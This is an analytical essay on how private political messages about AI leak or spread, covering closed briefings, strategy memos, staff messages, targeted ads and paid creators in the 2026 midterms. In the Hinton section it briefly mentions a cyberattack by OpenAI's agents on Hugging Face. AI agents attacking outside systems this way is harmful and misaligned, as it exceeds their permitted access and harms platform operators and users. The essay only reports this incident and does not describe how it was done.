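Organisers of closed meetings often invoke the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it or who else attended. The Rule doesn't keep the message private, so an attendee could obey it and still write that someone at a private briefing had told senators they had about a year to act on AI. If only a few prominent people talk that way, readers will guess the name, especially if the organiser has announced the speakers.

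The Rule is also only a promise. An organiser can stop inviting a guest who breaks it, but usually can't do much more.

"Off the record" is an agreement between a source and a journalist, normally that the journalist will not publish what the source says. Both must agree to it beforehand. It does not bind anyone else in the room, and the journalist may get the same information from one of them. Reporters don't all use the phrase the same way, so a careful speaker asks the reporter what it means.

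A source can sometimes sue over a broken promise. Two newspapers promised a political consultant anonymity and then named him, and he lost his job. Years later, in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the newspapers from his claim.

More often, a speaker assumes that a conversation is confidential when nobody has agreed to that. Sam Bankman-Fried was a large donor to work on AI risk. In November 2022, after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, he exchanged messages with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist he knew, and dismissed much of his public talk about ethics as a game. Vox published the messages, and he said afterwards that he had thought he was talking to a friend.

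Text messages to reporters can cause trouble even when the sender knows who is reading. In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, an advocacy group funded by the super PAC Leading the Future, texted a journalist at Transformer that four entities paid for his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". A spokesman for the super PAC told Transformer that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. The two statements can't both be literally true, though Leamer may have used "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman.

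### Hinton's "maybe a year"

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, to a private briefing on AI for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) gave the date six days ahead, so reporters knew when to come. It also named two other speakers: Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

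When asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to an NBC report retold in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). The NDTV article appears to place the answer inside the briefing, but it doesn't explain how NBC learned of it. An attendee may have passed it on, or Hinton may have repeated it when he spoke to reporters afterwards. He told them that AI was now designing better AI and that "We need to slow down." Since he gave the press much the same warning, an opponent would have found little to expose by comparing his private and public remarks.

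The remark still changed as it spread. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, a Turkish newspaper report, first gives "maybe a year" correctly, as the time left to put safeguards in place. Further down, it attaches the phrase to a different answer, in which Hinton said that many researchers now expected superintelligence in "only a few years". The merged quotation makes him seem to predict it within about a year. This looks like hurried editing rather than hostility, and Turkish readers had no easy way to notice the error.

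The phrase also contains no date. In November, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, was still reporting that Congress had "maybe a year" left, although about two months of that year had passed. For now, this helps Hinton's allies. The same article quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI development, saying action "can't wait until 2027".

Opponents may find the phrase more useful later. If no disaster has happened by the end of 2027, they can present it as a failed prediction, even though Hinton was giving lawmakers a deadline, not predicting when a catastrophe would happen. He could have made the phrase harder to misrepresent by naming a month and saying what he wanted Congress to pass by then.

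### Obama's remarks to donors

Barack Obama talked about AI with House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries at a private fundraiser on 10 September 2026. Three days later, Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that he thought AI could be "dangerous" if not properly managed. According to a fuller copy of the Reuters story on NDTV, the *Times* cited a partial transcript from Obama's office.

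PJ Media nevertheless told its readers that the comments "got leaked to the press". A guest may have tipped off the newspaper first, but the office agreed to publication by supplying the transcript, which makes the episode a context collusion. Calling the comments leaked suited PJ Media, which presented them as part of a Democratic "information op". Its readers may have given the comments more weight if they thought the comments were secret.

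PJ Media also altered the message, mostly in the words around its quotations. It reported that Obama told Democrats to make AI the top issue of the midterms. NDTV reported that he asked Jeffries for "a very public conversation" about AI policy if Democrats won the House, and wanted 2028 presidential candidates to make AI central to their plans. PJ Media also interpreted Obama's phrase "if we do get on top of it" to mean that government would take control. He had just complained that AI was moving fast "in private hands", so he evidently wanted a larger public role, but he doesn't propose a government takeover in any of the published quotations.

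To its credit, PJ Media printed what Obama said about AI helping with drug development and clean energy. Mint's *Barack Obama urges Democrats to develop a clear public AI safety plan* also mentions drug development. PJ Media also embedded a post from 14 September in which Obama called for a "more open, public and democratic conversation about AI". He made the same request at the fundraiser.

Still, the transcript was partial, and Obama's office chose the part. Outsiders can't tell what else the donors heard.

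### The remark attributed to Amodei

In August 2026, Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Dario Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Unlike the words in Romney's video and Jay Jones's texts, the alleged remark has no record to confirm its wording. Kahn's account gives no names, date or setting for the conversation.

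Anthropic's head of communications, Sasha de Marigny, called the claim "Complete and utter nonsense" on X. Amodei posted a long reply there to Baker's wider criticisms. Sacks correctly pointed out that the reply did not directly address the alleged remark, though Amodei did reject the idea behind it. He wrote that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but he distinguished this from a future with only a handful of companies. If Amodei had denied the remark himself, he would have answered Sacks, but he would also have repeated it to people who had never heard it.

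Baker's claim is hard to assess. Having several informants makes it more credible, unless they all heard the story from the same person. Amodei may have been joking, or discussing a hypothetical that others repeated without the "if", or he may have said nothing of the kind. Advocates who ban recording at their meetings protect themselves against clips, but they also give up the best evidence against a false report.

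Baker also accused Amodei of turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that warnings by AI leaders were not the main cause of the public's distrust, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Sacks then argued that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the US offices that issue driving licences. The rumour had prompted Amodei to reply, but he and Sacks argued mainly about regulation, on which both had already taken public positions.

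### Memos to candidates and technology companies

On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, Politico published a memo by Lehane titled "2028: The AI Election". According to the Romanian site DCNews, which retells Politico's story, Lehane had sent it privately to about six possible presidential candidates and to some members of Congress and other political figures. An anonymous source described who received it, and OpenAI declined to comment.

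Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, picks out the passages most likely to spread. Lehane imagined Democratic candidates raising their hands at an event in early 2028 to support a moratorium on data centres. He wrote that six months later the United States could lose its lead in AI to China for lack of computing power, and that this "could well be the 2028 version of the 2002 vote" for the Iraq war.

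That comparison suited Democrats with presidential ambitions, since Hillary Clinton's vote for the Iraq war hurt her in the 2008 primaries. People fighting a data centre near their homes may hear it as an accusation of helping China. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI's analysts had found likely Chinese influence operations spreading claims that AI construction was raising household electricity bills. Even if the analysts were right, many residents worry about their bills without foreign prompting. He also wanted to rename data centres "compute campuses", a phrase critics can ridicule on its own.

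Opponents could also use the memo's polling. Lehane reported that 66% of voters support continued AI development and 24% favour a pause. He openly broke the 66% down into 53% who want stronger safeguards and 13% who support continued development without asking for them. An advocate of regulation could quote the same poll as evidence that more than three-quarters of voters want either stronger safeguards or a pause.

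Two days after Politico's story, OpenAI published the text in its newsletter under the title *2028* and the description "a personal essay" (Lehane, 2026). The published version has the same poll figures and the same wording about a "third path" between AI "without speed limits" and control by "a self-appointed elite". Lehane had already published similar advice in the newsletter in *How to Win as an AI Populist*, written for candidates in the 2026 midterms.

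So he may have meant to publish the 2028 memo all along, in which case Politico's source only brought the date forward. Or OpenAI may have released it because it had already leaked. A recipient or someone at OpenAI could have given it to Politico. In either case, publishing the text was sensible, because readers could check the quotations and OpenAI could hardly seem to be hiding something.

Critics who read it mainly disputed its substance. Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center* reports that Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, noted that OpenAI's agenda in 2025 had focused on faster development and fewer regulatory obstacles. She also objected that Lehane's proposals did not oblige companies to share AI's gains with workers. Her first point concerns a change over time. A company that speaks differently once a new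 party is in power can seem to be tailoring its message, but it may also have changed its mind, and two statements made a year apart don't show that it told two audiences incompatible things.

It is also unclear how a memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, reached the press. Axios reported it first, and Common Dreams calls it "leaked" but does not explain how Axios obtained it. The committee warned Silicon Valley that data centres had become a political liability. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown was making opposition to them central to his campaign against the Republican senator Jon Husted. The committee wrote that if Husted "loses and data centers get the blame," politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one."

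The committee had good reason to want technology executives to read the document, and a news story would reach more of them than a private memo. That is a possible motive for releasing it, but it isn't evidence that the committee did.

The memo was awkward for Republicans, whoever released it, because their opponents could now quote a Republican committee conceding that a Republican might lose his seat over data centres. The committee also warned of what would follow if voters' perceptions were "not fixed quickly". Campaign staff ordinarily talk this way, but the phrase treats voters' objections as an image problem. Common Dreams reported the memo alongside an Echelon Insights poll in which 62% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their neighbourhood and 27% wanted one.

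The other side writes such memos too. Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) describes one in which Climate Power, an environmental group, advised Democrats to exploit the issue because "public opinion on data centers is cratering". The group suggested saying that Republicans had given data centres "a blank check" to raise bills and pollute the air. Axios labelled the story an exclusive, which often means the organisation itself provided the document.

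A strategy memo is easier to use against its author than a speech is, because it contains both an argument and the reasons it is expected to work. An opponent can quote those reasons to make the argument look insincere. Climate Power may well believe that data centres pollute the air, and the Republican committee may believe that data centres benefit Ohio, but quotations about polling will make both seem to care only about winning. Putting the tactical advice in a separate document would help a little, though that document could be forwarded too.

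### Messages to staff and group chats

Amodei's messages to his own employees have reached the press at least twice. In July 2025, *WIRED* reported on one in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He also expected accusations of hypocrisy, because he had argued publicly that democracies should stay ahead in AI.

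The message could be read as a change of position or as a difficult compromise between positions Amodei still held. He distinguished between taking money from Gulf states and letting them control powerful AI, and he could have defended that distinction in public. But he described the downside to staff more bluntly than companies usually do in announcements to investors. Some employees presumably thought better of him for being frank, but critics could quote his words as a confession.

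The second message did more obvious harm. In early March 2026, The Information published a memo Amodei had written during a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. OpenAI had just reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed much of OpenAI's approach as "safety theater" and suggested that the Trump administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not offered the president "dictator-style praise".

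The next day he apologised for the memo's tone. He said that Anthropic had not leaked it, that he had written it on a difficult day, and that it was already out of date. He did not withdraw its claims about OpenAI. But the memo had also insulted officials whose cooperation Anthropic still wanted. The damage would depend on how a few people reacted, as it would with a note mocking an undecided committee member.

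Both messages went to so many employees that Amodei could not know every reader's loyalties. An employee can copy a message in seconds, whether out of anger or out of admiration and a belief that outsiders should see it. An executive who needs to speak frankly to staff would do better to assume that the people he criticises will read it too.

Group chats are smaller, but their members may be more mixed than the conversation suggests, because the people who post tend to set the tone of a busy chat. Any member, including one who never posts, can take a screenshot. In July 2025, *The Washington Post* reported messages that the investor Marc Andreessen had sent to a WhatsApp group whose members included AI researchers and Trump administration officials. He called Stanford and MIT "mainly political lobbying operations fighting American innovation", although the group included academics who might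 not have agreed.

AI safety campaigners face a related problem on Discord, a service for running chat servers, some of which anyone can join. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI itself described the suspect's posts on its server. A group that discloses such posts can give numbers and context that an opponent's screenshot would omit, but it also confirms that the suspect was on its server.

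A chat server that anyone can join is public, even if it feels private to regular members. Reposting its messages is recirculation, which critics can do without an informant. A server that admits only approved members is closer to a private meeting, but moderators usually know little about newcomers beyond a username.

### ControlAI's briefings

Most closed meetings about AI never become news stories. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants binding rules against the development of superintelligence, has, unusually, written about its own. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez reports that she briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians from different parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. They included members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. She says the briefings were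 direct about both the dangers and ControlAI's proposed solutions.

ControlAI also asks lawmakers to sign a public statement. The statement cites the warning by scientists and AI company chiefs that AI could cause human extinction, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By December 2025, more than 100 UK parliamentarians had signed it. Because the statement set out the request, the group could hardly tell them in private that it wanted something milder.

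This is fairly good evidence that the private request matched the public one, though it all comes from ControlAI. García Martínez's post is not a transcript, and the evidence can't show whether the advisers stressed jobs to a Labour MP and national security to a Conservative, but those would be changes of emphasis. A parliamentarian who felt misled could also easily complain by asking to have their name removed from the public list.

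Closed meetings attract suspicion even when nothing leaks. Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington* criticises Altman for holding closed-door meetings on Capitol Hill and at the White House in the days after the Hugging Face attack. The article refers to what he "may have told legislators". Because the meetings were private, the critic had no damaging remark to quote, but Altman also had no public record to point to if anyone accused him of saying something worse than he did.

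The same article says technology companies retained 234 lobbyists to work on AI policy over six months. If each had only one private conversation a week with a lawmaker's office, they would have had about 6,000 in total. The true number is unknown, and so is the number of meetings safety groups held. Only a handful of private AI conversations became news stories in the same year.

Nobody can count the briefings that stayed private, so a list of known cases overstates how often closed settings leak. Several of the cases here inflate the count further, because the speaker's own side released the words or because nobody has established how they got out. But the list also misses leaks that nobody reported. If a legislative aide describes an advocate's briefing to a hostile company lobbyist, the advocate and the press may never find out.

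## Targeted ads, paid influencers and single-audience campaign groups

In the United States, a targeted ad normally leaves a public record, even though it goes only to people its sponsor has chosen. A reporter can find an ad made for Manhattan Democrats without knowing anyone who received it, whereas a private briefing usually stays private unless someone who attended talks about it.

### How outsiders find a targeted ad

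Meta and Google both run searchable ad archives. Meta's Ad Library keeps ads about elections, politics and social issues for seven years and includes spending figures for them. Google's Ads Transparency Center gives spending figures only for ads that Google classes as political, which in the US means ads featuring a candidate, an officeholder, a party or a ballot measure. An ad that says America must beat China at AI, and names no politician, could therefore have spending figures in Meta's archive but not in Google's.

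Super PACs must also tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) what they spend for or against a candidate, within a day or two for larger sums. Firms such as AdImpact monitor political ads and sell the data. Anyone who gets a leaflet or a text message can post a picture of it.

| Record | What outsiders can see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Ad Library | The ad, who paid, its dates, rough spending and views, and viewers' age, gender and state | Which list of voters the sponsor uploaded |
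| Google's Ads Transparency Center | Much the same, plus the ages, genders and places the sponsor chose | Spending on ads that Google does not class as political |
| FEC reports | The spender, the candidate, the amount, the date, the company paid and the super PAC's donors | The wording of the ad, and the names of people who gave to a nonprofit first |
| Ad-tracking firms | Estimated spending on a particular ad, and where it ran | Most leaflets and texts, and the full data for anyone who doesn't subscribe |
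| Recipients' photographs | The exact wording | How many other people got the message, and why the sponsor chose them |

Reporters often need more than one of these sources. The Texas Tribune used AdImpact's data to show that a super PAC had spent about $372,000 airing one ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running in a congressional primary in Texas. By late February, the group had spent a total of about $747,000 on him.

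FEC reports also name the company a super PAC paid, which can lead a reporter to the people who made an ad. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a campaign finance watchdog, alleged in a May complaint to the FEC that two AI super PACs had made this part of their reports useless. Each had paid more than 94% of its money to a single company. Both companies were formed on 30 October 2025, gave a Nevada mail centre as their address and had no website. If the complaint is right, the public cannot tell whether the same consultants wrote ads for both parties.

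Leaflets and texts are harder to trace because no archive collects them reliably. But some will reach people who belong to the other party, because voter lists contain errors and people share letterboxes.

The European Union's rules on political advertising took effect on 10 October 2025. They require political ads to carry a label that identifies the sponsor and leads to details of the cost and any targeting. A sponsor may use personal data to target an online political ad only if the person has explicitly agreed, and may not profile people by characteristics such as religion or political opinion. Google and Meta complained that the rules were too difficult to apply and stopped selling political ads in the EU. Meta's ban includes ads on social issues.

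On those platforms, Europeans got fewer political ads instead of better-labelled ones. An advocate in Europe can still reach one party's voters through ordinary posts, mailing lists or sympathetic creators. The rules cover creators paid to make political posts, but if a creator doesn't disclose the payment, somebody has to notice it.

### Two networks with an arm for each party

In the 2026 midterms, two rival AI networks each set up separate groups to address Republicans and Democrats.

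Leading the Future wants light national rules for AI. Its largest donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. By late April it had not reported buying any election ads itself, but it had sent money to American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats. Campaign Legal Center points out that the two groups' websites have almost identical mission statements, apart from the name of the party.

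Public First Action wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws without an adequate replacement. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it. It works with Jobs and Democracy PAC on the Democratic side and Defending Our Values PAC on the Republican side. Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February and another $20 million in July.

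Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reported on the eve of New York's 23 June primary that Leading the Future's groups had spent $23.5 million and Public First's groups had spent $16.6 million.

| Network and group | Audience | Message or purpose | Spending | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future: American Mission | Texas Republicans | Gober is a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" | About $372,000 on this ad | Before the March primary |
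| Leading the Future: Think Big | Manhattan Democrats | "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" | About $2.3 million on all its attacks on Alex Bores by mid-March | On air by February |
| Public First: Defending Our Values | Texas Republicans | Support for Carlos De La Cruz | Almost $480,000 in all | Before the March primary |
| Public First: Jobs and Democracy | Dallas Democrats | Support for Colin Allred | Close to $150,000 in all | By mid-March, ahead of a May runoff |

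The comparison is uneven because The Texas Tribune quotes the Gober ad but gives only the sums spent on De La Cruz and Allred. An FEC report likewise shows that a group spent money on a candidate, but not what it told voters.

None of the four groups has "AI" in its name, and the Tribune found that most of the AI super PACs' ads didn't mention AI either. The Gober ad came closest when it praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". The Tribune connects the omission to polls showing that most voters are sceptical of AI. A Texan who voted for Gober as a "MAGA warrior" may not have known that the group backing him wanted someone in Congress who would regulate AI lightly. Many voters would probably have wanted to know that, so leaving it out is more serious than choosing what to emphasise.

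Public First's candidates disagree about one of the network's main demands. Allred wants federal rules that leave state AI laws in place. Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican whom Defending Our Values backed with about $234,000, told the Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and hoped to help write President Trump's AI framework into law. The framework calls for Congress to override state laws that are too burdensome. Mealer also wants safeguards, so the group could defend backing her, but an opponent could reasonably ask which policy its money supports.

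Both networks supported Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes a Public First Action campaign that includes him. Leading the Future had pledged $5 million to his race, reportedly to improve its relations with the White House, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*.

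Leading the Future backed both parties, which caused it trouble with each. Popular Information reports that Trump's allies resented AI money going to anything except the president's agenda. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats in April, urging them to reject Leading the Future's support.

Critics of Public First have focused on its funding. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* notes that the group says it is fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was a technology company worth $380 billion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that its donations pay for public education and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

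Anthropic's restriction creates another problem for Public First, a nonprofit that also funds the super PACs. If none of Anthropic's money can go to elections, the money the super PACs received must have come from other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had come from donors whose names are not public. In the following quarter, the nonprofit gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million more, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

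### The ads against Alex Bores

Alex Bores is a New York state assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. He had worked for Palantir, a data analysis company with contracts from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

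An early ad against Bores argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". This fairly summarized Leading the Future's disagreement with him. A later ad was about immigration instead. It showed his LinkedIn page and said that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech".

Bores accused the network and its backers of hypocrisy. He said he had quit Palantir over the ICE contract, "choosing principle over my career and millions of dollars", while they had profited from it. Wright opened a CNN report, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, with the ad and called its funding "a twist" because Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among the network's backers. Spitfire News called the connection ironic. Neither outlet needed a leak, because the ad was on air and Lonsdale had defended the network's aims on television.

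Some versions of the charge go too far. CNN corrected its story to say that Palantir's current executives were not among Leading the Future's donors. The $250,000 gift that Campaign Legal Center lists from Lonsdale, made through his company, went to American Mission, the Republican arm, not to Think Big. He helped launch the network, but that gift doesn't show that he paid for the ad.

The donors' support for Trump is a better reason to doubt the ad's sincerity. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave millions to a super PAC supporting him, and in 2025 the Brockmans gave $25 million to another, according to Popular Information. They are unlikely to have funded a campaign against Bores because they objected to Trump's immigration enforcement.

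The ad ended "Manhattan is smarter than that", which suggests that its sponsors shared viewers' disapproval, though it did not say that they opposed ICE. Anyone who saw both this ad and the one for the "MAGA warrior" would have to conclude that at least one of them did not express the network's real view. Leading the Future could answer that it judges candidates only on AI and tells local voters whatever is relevant to them. That answer is consistent, but by giving it the network would admit that immigration was not the reason for the ad.

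Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June. As with the leaked remarks of earlier candidates, the result can't show whether the ads hurt him or the coverage of their funding helped him. AI groups had spent more than $15 million for and against him, in a crowded field. The day before the vote, Michigan Public reported that the advertising seemed mainly to have made him better known.

### Pitches to creators

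A sponsor can also pay people who already have the audience it wants. In 2026, marketing agencies offered social media creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video on behalf of Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. One agency, SM4, sent its pitch to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who reports on political money and influencers, and she published it in *WIRED* on 1 May.

The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from a critic of the industry, reprints parts of her article. The campaign had begun with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. Build American AI supplied a sample script in which the speaker has "just learned" that China might get her children's data. It ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" A briefing document showed the group now wanted to reach left-leaning political commentators and men who post about lifestyle.

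These documents were more damaging than the videos they led to. One mother told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. This is an ordinary opinion, and she labelled the post as an advertisement, though she did not name Build American AI. The sample script, however, showed that a sponsor had written a seemingly spontaneous worry in advance, and the briefing described the kind of people who were supposed to believe it.

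A pitch like this leaks easily because a sponsor has to send it to many people before any of them has agreed to keep it private. Suppose, for illustration, that each creator independently has a 2% chance of showing it to a reporter. The chance that at least one does so is about a third with twenty creators and nearly 90% with a hundred. Creators also publish for a living, and one who turns down the money has little reason to protect the sponsor. After Lorenz received her invitation, several others confirmed receiving similar ones, so Build American AI could hardly dismiss hers as a misunderstanding.

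Using an agency adds to the risk because the sponsor may not check every name on the agency's list. Contractors can embarrass a sponsor in other ways. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, reports that the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, found Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics. Leading the Future said that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship.

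Lorenz and the Midas Project's Tyler Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts on opposite sides of the AI debate, according to Obsolete. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posted violent imagery in the voice of someone who feared AI. Obsolete does not explain the connection, so it is unclear from its report whether the group controlled either account. If the group did pay for "John Doomer", it was giving a hostile audience messages that its opponents had never sent.

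AI safety groups pay creators as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, which supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60% of their output was about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 content projects. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, but one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

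The fellowship gave creators more freedom than Build American AI's sample lines did. It required them to discuss AI with a set frequency but, as far as the Inquirer reports, did not require them to reach any particular conclusion. One fellow posted mainly about work and jobs. Still, viewers might want to know that a creator who suddenly took an interest in AI was receiving funding, and the Inquirer does not report whether fellows disclosed this.

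The *SciShow* presenter, Hank Green, acknowledged his paid post for ControlAI and said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". These remarks make it hard to accuse him of reciting a script, but an opponent could also use his doubt about ControlAI's main warning against the group.

The safety groups' advice to creators could also cause trouble for the groups. At the fellowship's final event, Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, said that one of his had failed until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It then drew 10 million views. He had based the new title on a detail in an Anthropic research paper. He also said that stories of AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Critics could use these remarks, like a strategy memo, to show how he gets attention, and a newspaper was covering the event.

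People who campaign openly have less to hide. On 3 October, creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers began asking their followers to sign one public statement calling for an international slowdown in AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety, which supported the campaign. The creators may present the statement differently to different audiences, but anyone can compare their videos with it.

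### Humans First

The campaign group Humans First now addresses supporters of President Trump. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was an early organiser of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In May the group sent Trump a letter, signed by more than 60 of his allies, calling for government testing and approval of powerful AI models. In July it coordinated 142 protests against data centres in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026).

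The group began with a broader audience. When it launched in March, it called itself nonpartisan and had left-wing and right-wing coalitions, with Kremer leading the right-wing one. Spitfire News attended a town hall in a Manhattan church that month and found a liberal-leaning audience, some wearing clothes supporting New York's socialist mayor. All three speakers had a background in left-wing organising. Yet MAGA members appeared throughout the group's social media accounts, where anyone at the church could have seen them.

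Reporters traced the group's origins partly through California incorporation records, which show that two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in January 2026. NBC News reported that the Center had incubated the group and lent it money to start up. An organiser had already disclosed the incubation to Spitfire News when its reporter asked about funding.

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* has the fullest account of how it recruited Kremer. Brendan Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organiser who now runs an AI safety group, said that members of the Center had asked him who could lead the conservative half. He recommended her. The idea was not simply the Center's, however. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who helped to found the group, had been using the phrase "Humans First" since May 2025 and said he discussed the project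 with the Center that summer. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given the Center millions, as Transformer discloses.)

The connection was awkward because Coefficient Giving has its roots in effective altruism, which many Trump supporters regard as left-wing. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. Coefficient Giving's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a large donor to Democrats.

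In March, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* used the incorporation records to accuse Humans First of astroturfing, or disguising a sponsor's campaign as a grassroots one. David Sacks shared the investigation. The Dossier says Elon Musk amplified Sacks's post, which had more than 21 million views. Transformer reports that Jordan Schachtel, who wrote the accusation, also advises Innovation Council Action, an industry-friendly group that backs Trump's AI policy.

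A month later Humans First dropped the nonpartisan label, made Kremer its chair and announced that its left-wing staff would form a separate organisation. Transformer thinks the criticism played a significant part. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right had a different "lexicon" and worked in completely different ways. Separating the two groups was a sensible way to keep their audiences apart, but outsiders had already noticed both. The Dossier presented the announcement as an admission of guilt.

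Kremer answered the accusation about money more directly, saying that Humans First had taken nothing from Moskovitz, that he had not given to the Center for several years, and that the group had become independent before she joined. She told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the Center's loan, but she would not disclose its size. Coefficient Giving granted the Center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, so some of Moskovitz's money may have reached Humans First indirectly. Publishing the size and terms of the loan would have been a better answer.

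Several other claims come only from hostile writers. The Dossier calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle" and says that its staff deliver a message "drafted by" left-wing donors, but it produces no draft or instruction from a donor. It also says NBC confirmed its central claims, but other reporting supports the incorporation and the loan, not a plan to censor anyone. A consultant at the Republican firm Targeted Victory claimed that protesters in one of the group's photographs were AI-generated, and Transformer found that he was apparently wrong.

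Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) says that Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists are behind Humans First. Its evidence, from a Fox News review, is that a Green Party chapter organised one protest near Chicago and a Green Party candidate organised another. Humans First had invited local groups to sign up, so this doesn't show who runs the organisation. Townhall also says that five protests drew few people, which isn't much evidence about turnout at the other 137.

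Transformer's reporter went to one of the protests, in New Jersey, where more than 30 people opposed a local data centre. Some progressives had emailed the local organiser beforehand, fearing that Humans First supported causes they hated. She did not know about Kremer's role on 6 January until a journalist told her on the day of the protest. Few of the protesters knew much about Humans First beyond its name. Some would clearly have wanted to know more before attending, so the group's conservative message made it less appealing to people who agreed with it about data centres.

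Humans First may not have convinced the White House. An anonymous source quoted in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) said that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence" there. The source may have wanted to discourage other conservatives from joining, but the White House generally opposed the approval system the group wanted at that point.

Irreplaceable, another single-audience group, recruits students to protest against AI. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* connected it to the Center for AI Safety through a strategist who worked for both and an announcement to effective altruists that said the campaign originated at the Center. The announcement was meant to introduce the strategist to allies, but a critic used it to question whether the campaign was grassroots.

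Build American AI has also claimed grassroots support. Transformer reports that the organisation spent almost half a million dollars creating a group whose "grassroots" mailing list came mostly from paid ads. In August, Build American AI announced a campaign in favour of data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It gave the news first to Axios, which reported it in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Opponents in those states could therefore learn about the ads in advance without searching an ad library.

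Innovation Council, the industry-friendly counterpart to Humans First among Trump's supporters, plans to spend a reported $100 million and does not disclose its donors. It put up web pages that called concerns about AI's safety, energy use and effect on jobs "hoaxes", then took them down. Popular Information still found them because Bing had indexed them.

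## Estimating which channels are most exposed

The known cases include only messages that spread beyond their intended audience, so an advocate choosing between a podcast and a closed briefing has to estimate the risk of each herself. She can make a rough estimate by splitting the risk into four parts and judging each separately.

1. *Capture.* How likely is it that someone outside the intended audience gets hold of the words? She should count everyone who will have a copy, including aides and contractors.
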